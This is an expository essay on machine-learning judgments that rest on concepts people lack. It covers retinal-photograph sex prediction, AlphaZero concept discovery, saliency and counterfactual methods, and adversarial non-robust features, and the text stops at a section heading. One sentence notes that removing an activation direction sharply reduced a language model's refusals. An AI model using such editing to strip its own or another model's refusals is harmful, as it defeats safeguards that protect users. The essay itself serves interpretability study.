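# AI judgments that rely on concepts humans do not possess

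## What it is for a judgment to rest on a concept people lack

Some machine-learning systems make correct judgments using patterns that no person had noticed, named or explained. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that can tell men from women by a photograph of the back of the eye. Retina specialists cannot readily do this and knew of no distinct difference to look for, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021). *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero, a program that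 learned chess without human examples, instead drew its queen back and regrouped on the other side of the board. This slow plan was the only one that kept White's advantage.

In each case the judgment is good, but the leading experts cannot say what it rests on. The grandmaster can see every piece on the board, while the ophthalmologist may be unable to see the relevant difference, so an explanation that satisfied one could be useless to the other.

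### How a trained network arrives at a judgment

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. In the retinal case, the input is the pixel values of a photograph and the output is a score for each sex. Between them are layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using stored multipliers called weights. The network that Poplin and colleagues used had 22 million weights, all initially set at random. For each training photograph, the training procedure compared the network's output with the recorded answer and shifted the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on photographs from 284,335 patients, the network gave good answers for eyes not used in training, although nobody had written a rule about eyes. AlphaZero learned from its own games rather than from labelled pictures, and it pairs its network with a search through possible continuations, but the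 network is of the same kind.

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input, so they change from photograph to photograph, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a property of the input, or a pattern in these activations, on which the output depends. Features rarely correspond to single numbers that researchers could look up. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit both to explain what they can measure.

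Researchers often posit a feature as a concept vector, a direction in the activations that they take to represent a concept. Suppose a layer has m activations, z₁ to zₘ. A concept vector v has one number for each, and the sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₘzₘ measures how strongly the concept is present. With three activations and v = (1, 0, −1), an input whose activations are (5, 2, 1) scores 4, and one whose activations are (1, 2, 3) scores −2. Real layers are far bigger. One of those that Schut and colleagues searched in AlphaZero has 16,384 activations. They looked for vectors that were mostly zeros and gave higher scores along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along a line it rejected.

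A vector can correlate with a concept but play no part in producing the output, so researchers also test what happens when they change it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from language models in which removing one direction from the activations sharply reduced the model's refusals and adding it increased them. This is much stronger evidence than correlation, but researchers are still assuming that concepts take the form of directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption and accept that their method may miss concepts stored in other forms. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle.

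Results like the retinal one are usually reported as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Here, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's eye. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ordering yields 1. If two men score 0.9 and 0.4 and two women score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four man–woman pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for whether the patient smoked. The AUC differs from the share of correct answers. For example, a later model by Korot and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of photographs correctly. A high AUC also doesn't show which feature the model used, or whether that feature belongs to the eye or to the camera.

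### What it takes to have a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". Knowledge is information that helps to solve a task, and a unit is minimal, containing nothing irrelevant. They also set a practical test: one agent can transfer the concept to another, and the second agent then does better on new cases. For example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can find the beak on an unfamiliar bird.

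The second agent need not be a person. In the AlphaZero work, it was first an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero's network, and only later a group of grandmasters. A distinction that one network can pass to another could therefore meet the whole definition even if no human could learn it, and the definition is better for allowing this.

Philosophers disagree about what having a concept involves. Some hold that it is an ability, chiefly the ability to sort new cases correctly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing people's grasp of "machine concepts" in a similar way, by showing them new examples and seeing whether they can predict the model's verdict. The usual worry is that sorting is too easy to be enough for having a concept. A thermostat sorts cold rooms from warm ones, but nobody credits it with a concept of cold. Anyone who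 requires more, such as the capacity to draw inferences from the concept and to notice when one has misapplied it, may well doubt that the retinal network has any concepts.

A geometric account, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed and Pierucci and colleagues take up, is more helpful here because it shows exactly what could be missing. It treats a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are the ways things can resemble each other. Blue, for example, is a region in the space of hue, brightness and saturation. A person can lack a concept because they lack one of the dimensions, or because they have all the dimensions but have never drawn that boundary. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one. English speakers can see the difference, but their language doesn't require them to mark it.

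To ask what machine judgments rest on, we need only the thin sense of "concept", which is a distinction that an agent can apply to new cases and use to solve a task. A nameable concept is one for which people already have a word or a short description. A machine-only concept is a stable distinction that a model uses in its judgments and for which people so far have no concept. The distinction must be stable and used because even a layer with only ten possible states allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of dividing those states into two groups, and nearly all of them are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues therefore count a distinction as the model's own only if something inside the model tracks it reliably across inputs and helps produce the output.

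### What people know and what the machine knows

Schut and colleagues use H for the concepts and knowledge that people have, together with the abilities these bring, and M for the machine's equivalent. The two sets overlap. King safety, for instance, is an old idea among chess players, and researchers have found correlates of it inside chess programs. Some human concepts lie outside M. Machine-only concepts lie in M − H, the set of what the machine has and people do not.

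The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators. It is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, say only that AlphaGo may have had some general concept behind the move, and that nobody yet understands what it was. Superhuman play can also come from sheer computing power, as Schut and colleagues grant, or from new reasoning over things people already know. A surprising success is therefore a reason to look for a concept in M − H, but doesn't establish that there is one.

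The overlap is also less secure than it looks in the diagram. Researchers found a single unit in a language network whose activity followed the positive or negative tone of a text, and they named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather label it with a new word, because it probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment, and the familiar name hides those differences.

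Pierucci and colleagues instead define H as the subset of M that people can adequately interpret. The rest of M is much the same as the earlier M − H, but their definition excludes human concepts that the model lacks. Those concepts are worth including when the subject is explanation, because a person may ask for a reason in terms that correspond to nothing in the model.

H also depends on whose concepts are counted and when. In the AlphaZero study, H was the knowledge of grandmasters, whose games stood in for human chess knowledge. A casual player's H is much smaller, as is a patient's when the subject is retinas. H also changes as people learn. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, found that 26 ophthalmologists who could do no better than chance at telling sex from retinal photographs improved markedly after a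 brief training session. Part of what had been in M − H was then in H, at least for those 26.

### Four ways to lack what the model uses

People may not perceive the feature at all. Korot and colleagues ran their model on 714 retinal photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade, and it still identified the person's sex correctly in 77.0% of them. They suspect that the signal lies in slight variations in brightness between pixels, which people probably cannot tell apart. If so, an explanation has to begin by making those variations visible, through magnification, false colour or a measuring instrument. A new word would not help someone looking at the original photograph. But the training result is a reason for caution about this diagnosis, because failing to notice a feature can look just like being unable to see it.

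The chess player, by contrast, can see everything relevant but lacks a name for the concept, a theory of it, or both. Schut and colleagues offer a rough label for the concept behind AlphaZero's queen retreat, dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. Worked examples help here, and a new word might help once people have absorbed the examples. Hewitt and colleagues point to the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm, cosy sociability that a foreigner can enjoy without having a short way to say it. They note that a new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. A missing theory is a separate gap. A doctor might learn to see that some patch of the retina tends to be darker in men and describe it in ordinary words, but have no idea why. More study of the network may not help with that, because the answer would have to come from biology.

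Other judgments consist of familiar parts, but too many for a person to hold in mind together. An example from outside machine learning is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes the proof's 1,482 configurations, which took over a thousand hours of computer time to check. A mathematician can follow the check of any one configuration. Mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave no insight into why the theorem holds, not because they doubted the computer's accuracy. Explaining such a case calls for a compression, meaning a shorter account that keeps most of what matters and makes clear what it leaves out.

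Finally, there may be concepts that people could never learn. No clear case exists, and it is hard to see how an experiment could establish one, since people may fail to learn a concept only because it was taught badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), for example, recounts a study by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but applied it to new cases once they had a written definition produced by a program. The most likely candidates for unlearnable concepts are adversarial examples, inputs with small and seemingly meaningless changes that flip a model's answer. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will not be able to reason about them. If unlearnable concepts do exist, they cannot be explained in the ordinary sense, but people could still know something about them. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating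 a representation from interpreting it. Researchers could locate a pattern, measure when it is active and record what happens when they suppress it, even if they could not say what it stands for. People could then learn how reliable a judgment that relies on the pattern is, and when it fails.

One judgment can involve several of these at once. A network might combine hundreds of retinal measurements, a few of them invisible to the eye and most of them unexplained by any theory.

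### What disclosure and expertise would cure

Complaints about opaque algorithms often concern deliberate secrecy by companies or states, or technical illiteracy, rather than concepts people lack. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes both from the opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. A bank that hides its scoring formula can disclose it, and a customer who cannot read the source code can get training or ask an expert. Neither remedy would help people understand a concept that only a machine has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that the people who study a network can know every weight, measure any activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still not understand the system.

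In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on Burrell's scheme by dividing the opacity that remains after secrecy and illiteracy are set aside. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. To understand a model, they say, a person must at a minimum be able to work out the correct output from the inputs in their head. This is harder when equal changes in an input produce unequal changes in the output, when the output rises and then falls as an input grows, or when it jumps suddenly. The number of variables matters most, because nobody can picture more than three dimensions.

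A model is nonintuitive when people can read its rule but can't sensibly explain why it holds. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example of a simple but nonintuitive rule from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. An inscrutable model needs a usable description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas argue that requiring models to use causes rather than correlations would not solve the problem, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as complex and unexpected.

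A model is inscrutable in this sense when it has too many parts for a person to hold in mind together, and a regularity is nonintuitive when people can see it but have no theory to explain it. Features that people cannot perceive fit these categories less neatly. Selbst and Barocas mention in a footnote that a network may construct features with no equivalent in human cognition, which they count as another aspect of inscrutability. They set the matter aside, reasoning that models in fields like credit mostly use inputs that experts have crafted by hand, such as length of employment. A network that classifies retinal photographs instead starts from pixels, and training alone determines which combinations of them matter.

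## Features people do not see: sex and heart risk from retinal photographs

Predicting sex was a side result of a 2018 journal paper by Poplin and colleagues, a team mostly at Google. They wanted to know whether a photograph of the retina could help doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. The photograph is quick and cheap to take, and it shows blood vessels without any cutting or injections. Heart-risk calculators use information such as age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, so the team trained networks to predict these from the photograph alone.

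The team trained the networks on retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers aged 40 to 69, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. It tested them on 12,026 other Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients. The Biobank volunteers were mostly white and free of diabetes, while the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic, but the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups.

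The network's predictions of age among the Biobank volunteers were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the group's average age every time. Its other predictions, including the one for smoking, were weaker. The typical error for systolic blood pressure was about 11 points, compared with 15 for guessing the average, and its predictions of body mass index were only slightly better than guessing the average.

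### Heart risk may come from familiar facts

The team also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 0.72 on the same people, and so did a combination of age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking. Age alone reached 0.66.

The network most likely estimated age, sex and blood pressure from the photograph, and these estimates carried most of the information about risk. If it had found a separate sign of heart disease, adding its output to the ordinary facts should have improved the prediction. Adding it raised the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.73 for the five facts, and did not raise it for SCORE. However, only 105 of the 11,835 people in the comparison had a cardiac event, which is too few to reveal a small gain, so the result isn't conclusive.

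A network that seems to predict one trait from a retinal photograph can easily be detecting another trait that is correlated with it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from photographs to score 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese town of Kumejima on a scale from masculine to feminine. Smokers' eyes were more masculine on average than non-smokers'. But 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared smokers with non-smokers of the same sex. A network trained to identify smokers in Kumejima could therefore do fairly well by detecting only whether an eye was a man's.

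Sex itself is the more puzzling result, because no familiar sign in the retina could explain it.

### Replications

Other teams soon obtained similar results. One in Seoul reached an AUC of 0.96, according to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), though it did not test its network on photographs from elsewhere. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (2021), Betzler, Yang and colleagues studied nearly 10,000 Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore. They reached an AUC of 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs and 0.87 when they used single photographs.

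Performance falls in eye clinics, where many patients have damaged retinas. The model that Korot and colleagues trained on Biobank photographs dropped from 86.5% accuracy to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model was right for 69.4% of those eyes and 85.4% of the rest.

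Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a hospital in Bern, without excluding any for disease or quality. Their AUC was only 0.80. The Bern network's training data included plenty of diseased eyes, so a lack of them may not be why Korot's network scored lower at Moorfields. It seems more likely that disease damages or hides some of the anatomy that these networks depend on, although the Bern photographs also varied more in quality and in how much of the retina they covered.

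Munk and colleagues also trained networks on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected light to show the retina's layers in cross-section. These networks reached an AUC of 0.90, and 0.95 for healthy eyes. OCT scans are not colour photographs, so a quirk of the retinal camera is unlikely to fully explain the networks' accuracy.

### Saliency maps: where, not what

Researchers often study what a network depends on by making a saliency map, also called an attention map or heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Poplin and colleagues made 100 maps for each prediction and asked three ophthalmologists to mark which anatomical features each map highlighted, without telling them what the network was predicting. For blood pressure, 98% of the maps highlighted the vessels. For sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic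 nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted the vessels. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained for the purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97.

A saliency map also does not show which property of a region matters. The optic disc could be informative because of its shape, its colour, the brightness of the surrounding tissue or the angles at which vessels leave it, and the map might look the same in every case. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe this as knowing the "where" but not the "what".

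Better maps have the same limitation. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how their network's score changed at each position. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the region around the fovea, at the centre of the macula, did so in about half. In 2021 Ilanchezian and colleagues used a BagNet, a type of network that scores small patches of an image separately and then combines the scores, so its map shows the calculation itself rather than a later estimate of it. According to Delavari and colleagues, most of the evidence for "male" came from the disc and most of that for "female" from the macula, but the BagNet study could not identify the features in either place.

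Photographs that happen to lack a region offer another test. Betzler and colleagues found 649 with the disc out of frame. Their AUC on these was 0.69, well below their usual score but still better than guessing. In a random sample of predictions that Munk and colleagues checked by hand, their network was right in 70% of cases where the disc and macula were visible, but in only 25 of the 54 (46%) where they were not. They conclude that the prediction works only when both are visible, but 54 photographs are too few to rule out a weak signal elsewhere.

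These results also bear on Korot's finding that a network could classify photographs too poor for specialists to grade. The specialists rejected any photograph too blurred to rule out microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels. A rejected photograph could still show the disc clearly enough to be useful, so the finding is weaker evidence of a signal people cannot see than it first appears.

### Starting from what people can measure

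Yamashita and colleagues started instead with features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure, such as the shape of the disc, the angles of the vessels and the colour of the tissue around the disc. In 2020 they photographed the retinas of 112 young Japanese adults and measured about 40 such features. They combined the measurements by logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To stop the formula from fitting accidents of a small sample, they penalised large weights. They tested the formula on each eye after fitting it to all the others.

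The AUC was 0.78. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and greener tissue around the disc. Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about two of 40 would look significant by chance even if men's and women's eyes were identical. This is a good reason to doubt individual differences, but a weaker reason to doubt the AUC, which came from eyes left out of the fitting. They also object that the measurements came from clinical knowledge, so a network might not use them at all.

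Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) later followed 109 schoolchildren for three years in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. The AUC for judging sex was 0.56 at age eight and a half, fell to 0.46 a year later, and then rose to 0.66 and 0.73. They attribute the rise to puberty. The sample is small, but a signal that grows as children mature is more likely to come from the eye than from the camera.

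Dieck and colleagues tested other explanations for how their network, which was right 82.9% of the time, told the sexes apart. One was that it detected a pattern caused by women's two X chromosomes. Only one of the two is active in each cell, which might affect how the light-sensitive cells are arranged. The team gave the network 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who develop as female but have a single X chromosome. The network still classified 33 of them as female, so the team rejected the idea. The team also marked the position and size of the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the values for men and women largely overlapped.

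After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they did find a difference in the angles between vessels. They built an online quiz that taught people to use such signs. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54% on the final test, only slightly better than guessing, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

### From visualisations to verified differences

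Delavari and colleagues wanted to start from a network rather than from clinical knowledge, but to treat its visualisations only as a source of ideas. They trained the network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its saliency maps highlighted the disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also used a program to gradually alter photographs to increase the network's "male" or "female" output. Making a photograph more "male" added thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels and made the disc stand out, while making it more "female" faded the disc.

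The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures that they could check by measurement. Some concerned the vessels, such as their total length, and others the disc, such as its area. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine showed the expected difference. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five were confirmed. The table gives the size of each difference as a fraction of the normal spread among people.

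| Difference in men's eyes | First test (100 photographs) | Second test (400 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| More branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper quarter on the temple side covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Every difference shrank, most of them severely. This is normal when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample, which is why the second test was necessary. The saliency maps highlighted the disc, but none of the hypotheses about the disc's own size, brightness or edge survived, and only the one about the darkness of the tissue around it did.

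Differences this small are of little use on their own. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. Yamashita and colleagues argue that networks succeed by combining many weak features, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. Adding up k independent features of equal strength multiplies the separation between the sexes by √k. If each feature had a strength of 0.30, combining 25 would give an AUC of about 0.86, and combining roughly 80 would give 0.97. Real features overlap (a retina with more branches will also have more branching points), so the number needed would be higher.

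Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, a participant saw a man's and a woman's photograph side by side and had to choose the man's. Training took about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% before training to 65.9% after it, and the laypeople's from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. During practice the laypeople did better, at 80.2% against 74.3%, but both groups' accuracy fell once the feedback stopped.

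Accuracy at choosing the man from a pair measures the same thing as an AUC, so these scores can be compared directly with those of the study's own network, which reached 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. People and the network could have reached similar accuracy using different cues, so the similarity does not justify the researchers' interpretation that people had absorbed what the network had learned. Every participant had both the presentation and the practice, and some may have picked up other cues from the feedback. The network was also a weak one, trained on about 3,300 photographs. The experiment establishes that people can learn to see some sex differences in the retina, but it reveals little about how a network reaches 0.97.

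### Generated counterfactual photographs

Researchers can more directly identify which feature a network uses, not just its location, by changing one thing in a photograph and seeing whether the network's output changes. They do this with generated counterfactual images, which show how the same eye would look if some attribute were stronger or weaker.

Lang and colleagues, also at Google, began with a classifier that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.94. They trained a second network, a generator, to rebuild each photograph so that it resembled the original and received the same output from the classifier. A program then turned each of the generator's thousands of internal settings up and down, one at a time, across 1,000 photographs, and kept the settings that often changed the classifier's output substantially. Finally, a panel that included ophthalmologists, engineers and social scientists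 looked at the altered images and tried to describe and explain the changes.

The method linked smoking to widened veins and high blood pressure to narrowed arteries. Doctors already knew both signs, which supports the idea that the heart-risk predictions rely at least partly on concepts people can name. For sex, six attributes passed the automatic filter, and the panel assessed one in detail. Making the blood vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible pushed the output towards "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel suspected that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in the data might explain the discrepancy.

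The wider study also covered chest X-rays and photographs of the outer eye. For some attributes, the experts could see the change in an animation but could not clearly describe it or explain why it mattered. There may be more such attributes than the published results suggest, because an expert chose which ones the panel would discuss, partly by how clearly visible they were.

Generators have since become more convincing. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, produced images that experts could not tell from real ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes the goal of such work as a minimal, realistic and meaningful change that flips the classifier's decision. Both papers study eye disease rather than sex. A realistic image can still mislead if the generator changes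 several things together, such as a feature of the eye and the tint of a particular camera. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) proposes a generator that separates patients' characteristics from technical factors, because a network could use a camera's tint as a shortcut.

### What is still unknown

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks to predict sex from photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes, after matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The AUC was 0.72, or 0.75 for a network first trained to classify healthy eyes. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outlying vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's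 eyes differently, but accept that the maps cannot show which features the networks use. The BagNet study, which was not about diabetes, found a similar division, so the pattern may have little to do with the disease.

The five differences from the 2023 experiment are present in real eyes, but the experiment did not test whether altering them changes a network's output. Lang's choroid attribute does change a network's output, but could be peculiar to the Biobank volunteers. The visibility of the choroid is the best candidate for a sex difference that both exists beyond those volunteers and changes a network's output. Yamashita's schoolboys had more "tessellated" retinas than the girls, meaning that the choroid's vessels showed through more, which is the same direction that Lang and colleagues found. The maps that Munk and colleagues made from OCT scans also highlighted the choroid. But its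 visibility can't be the whole answer, because Dieck and colleagues' network still did well on photographs whose processing had largely evened out such differences in colour.

As of March 2026, Yamashita and colleagues could reach an AUC of 0.80 with a formula based on 42 measurements, and they wrote that the features behind the networks' success "remain elusive". Part of the gap between the formula's 0.80 and the networks' 0.97 may reflect the amount of data. They fitted the formula to 1,653 eyes, while Poplin's networks learned from 284,335 patients. Networks trained on a few thousand photographs do no better than the formula.

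Researchers disagree about what accounts for the rest. Yamashita and colleagues expect it to be many faint differences in things people can already measure. Dieck and colleagues think there are further features that are unknown, or that people might not even be able to conceive of. Taking the familiar measurements from a sample as large as Poplin's would help decide between them, because if the AUC stayed near 0.80, a shortage of data could no longer explain the gap.

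## Telling an unknown concept from an artefact of the data

When a network succeeds at something experts cannot do, it may be using a real regularity that people had missed, or a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but not for the reason that matters. If most of the men in a set of retinal photographs had gone to one clinic and most of the women to another, and the clinics used different makes of camera, a network could tell the men from the women by the make of camera. Testing it on more photographs from the same two clinics would not expose the problem, because sex and camera would be correlated in those too.

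People usually catch shortcuts by recognising the feature a model relies on. A radiologist who learns that a network responds to a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray knows that the marker has nothing to do with disease. When nobody can see or name the feature, researchers need other ways to find out where it comes from.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Some of the clearest evidence that networks use features people do not see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer. A network that recognises a panda may label it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors can come from features that help the network classify ordinary images. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws unrelated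 to that process.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. If cats have the label y = 1 and dogs have y = −1, the feature is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust when the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose the average is 0.9 for the shape of the ears and 0.2 for some faint texture, and small changes can lower either average by 0.5. Ear shape still averages 0.4, but the texture drops to −0.3 and now points to the wrong animal on average, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including the texture.

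To test whether networks learn such features, the team first trained a network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they then picked a target class at random, adjusted the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the photograph to that class, and replaced the correct label with the target. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". Finally, they trained a new network only on the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

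The new network classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. To a person, the altered training set looked like randomly labelled photographs, which should have taught the network nothing.

In a harder version, the team always replaced a given class with the same wrong class, so that every dog, for example, became a "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and be wrong almost every time, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. On larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, accuracy was 87.9% in the random version and 64.4% in the systematic one, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

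The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it leaves open whether people could learn the patterns or see them with an instrument. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which labels a machine had given them. They did well above chance, but many of those images had visible patterns. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* that an adversarial change is formally equivalent to a counterfactual explanation, but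 it is currently no use as an explanation.

### Objections to the experiment

Other researchers largely replicated the results but disagreed about what they meant. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a tiny change could add a trace of a visible feature, such as a slightly more ship-like outline, and that a network might learn from that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that this can happen when the target classes are random. But it cannot explain the 43.7% from the systematic version, where the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, so that lower figure is the better evidence.

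Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, so its knowledge could have leaked into the second through the altered photographs. The team accepted that something like this happens, but replied that the second network could do well on ordinary photographs only if the leaked knowledge consisted of features that work on them, which was their claim.

Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but no others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. They exploited flaws in that particular network, and Engstrom and colleagues said they had never meant to deny that such cases exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate examples that exploit one network's flaws from those that don't by checking whether a change that fools one network also affects four others of the same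 design, trained from different random starting weights. After they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while images designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

Removing non-robust features from the data has proved difficult. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features used by a network that resists adversarial changes, and reported that networks trained on it were also resistant. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, a network trained on the resulting images classified only 2.0% of images correctly under attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist. They found that the training images still contained non-robust features.

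Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labels. They built one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which do not use labels while the network is learning its features. One of these has the network fill in missing patches of a picture. With the method that suited them worst, the robust features still gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs gave, but the non-robust features gave only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

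The result is evidence against treating the invisible features as equal to the visible ones. It is weaker evidence that the invisible features are not real, because training a network to fill in missing patches does little to teach it a faint pattern that is useful only for telling cats from dogs.

### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner thinks the debate overlooks artefacts, which fall between real patterns and random noise. He uses the word for systematic, repeatable patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

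His other example comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and no finite number of extra waves removes the overshoot. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a recording of the heart's electrical activity, it could help someone measure the rhythm but seriously mislead someone using the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Whether a predictive artefact is safe to use therefore depends on the purpose and on knowing how the artefact arises.

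A neural network is also an instrument that transforms its input, so some of its non-robust features may be artefacts of the processing. For example, networks that generate pictures used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in them, until researchers traced the patterns to one operation and found ways to reduce them. Buckner allows that other features may be real patterns that people miss, just as many animals with four types of colour receptor can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. He would sort the predictive features that people cannot understand into artefacts and real patterns, and treat the artefacts with more suspicion until someone has a theory of their origin.

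Buckner also suggests analysing the same data with many different methods. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. The comparisons by Crawford and Li are tests of this sort, and Li's is more demanding because the training methods differ so much. But if a scanner leaves a mark on every image in a collection, every network trained on that collection can learn it. Agreement between networks therefore does not rule out shortcuts in the data, which are the main worry in medicine.

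### Recognising the hospital

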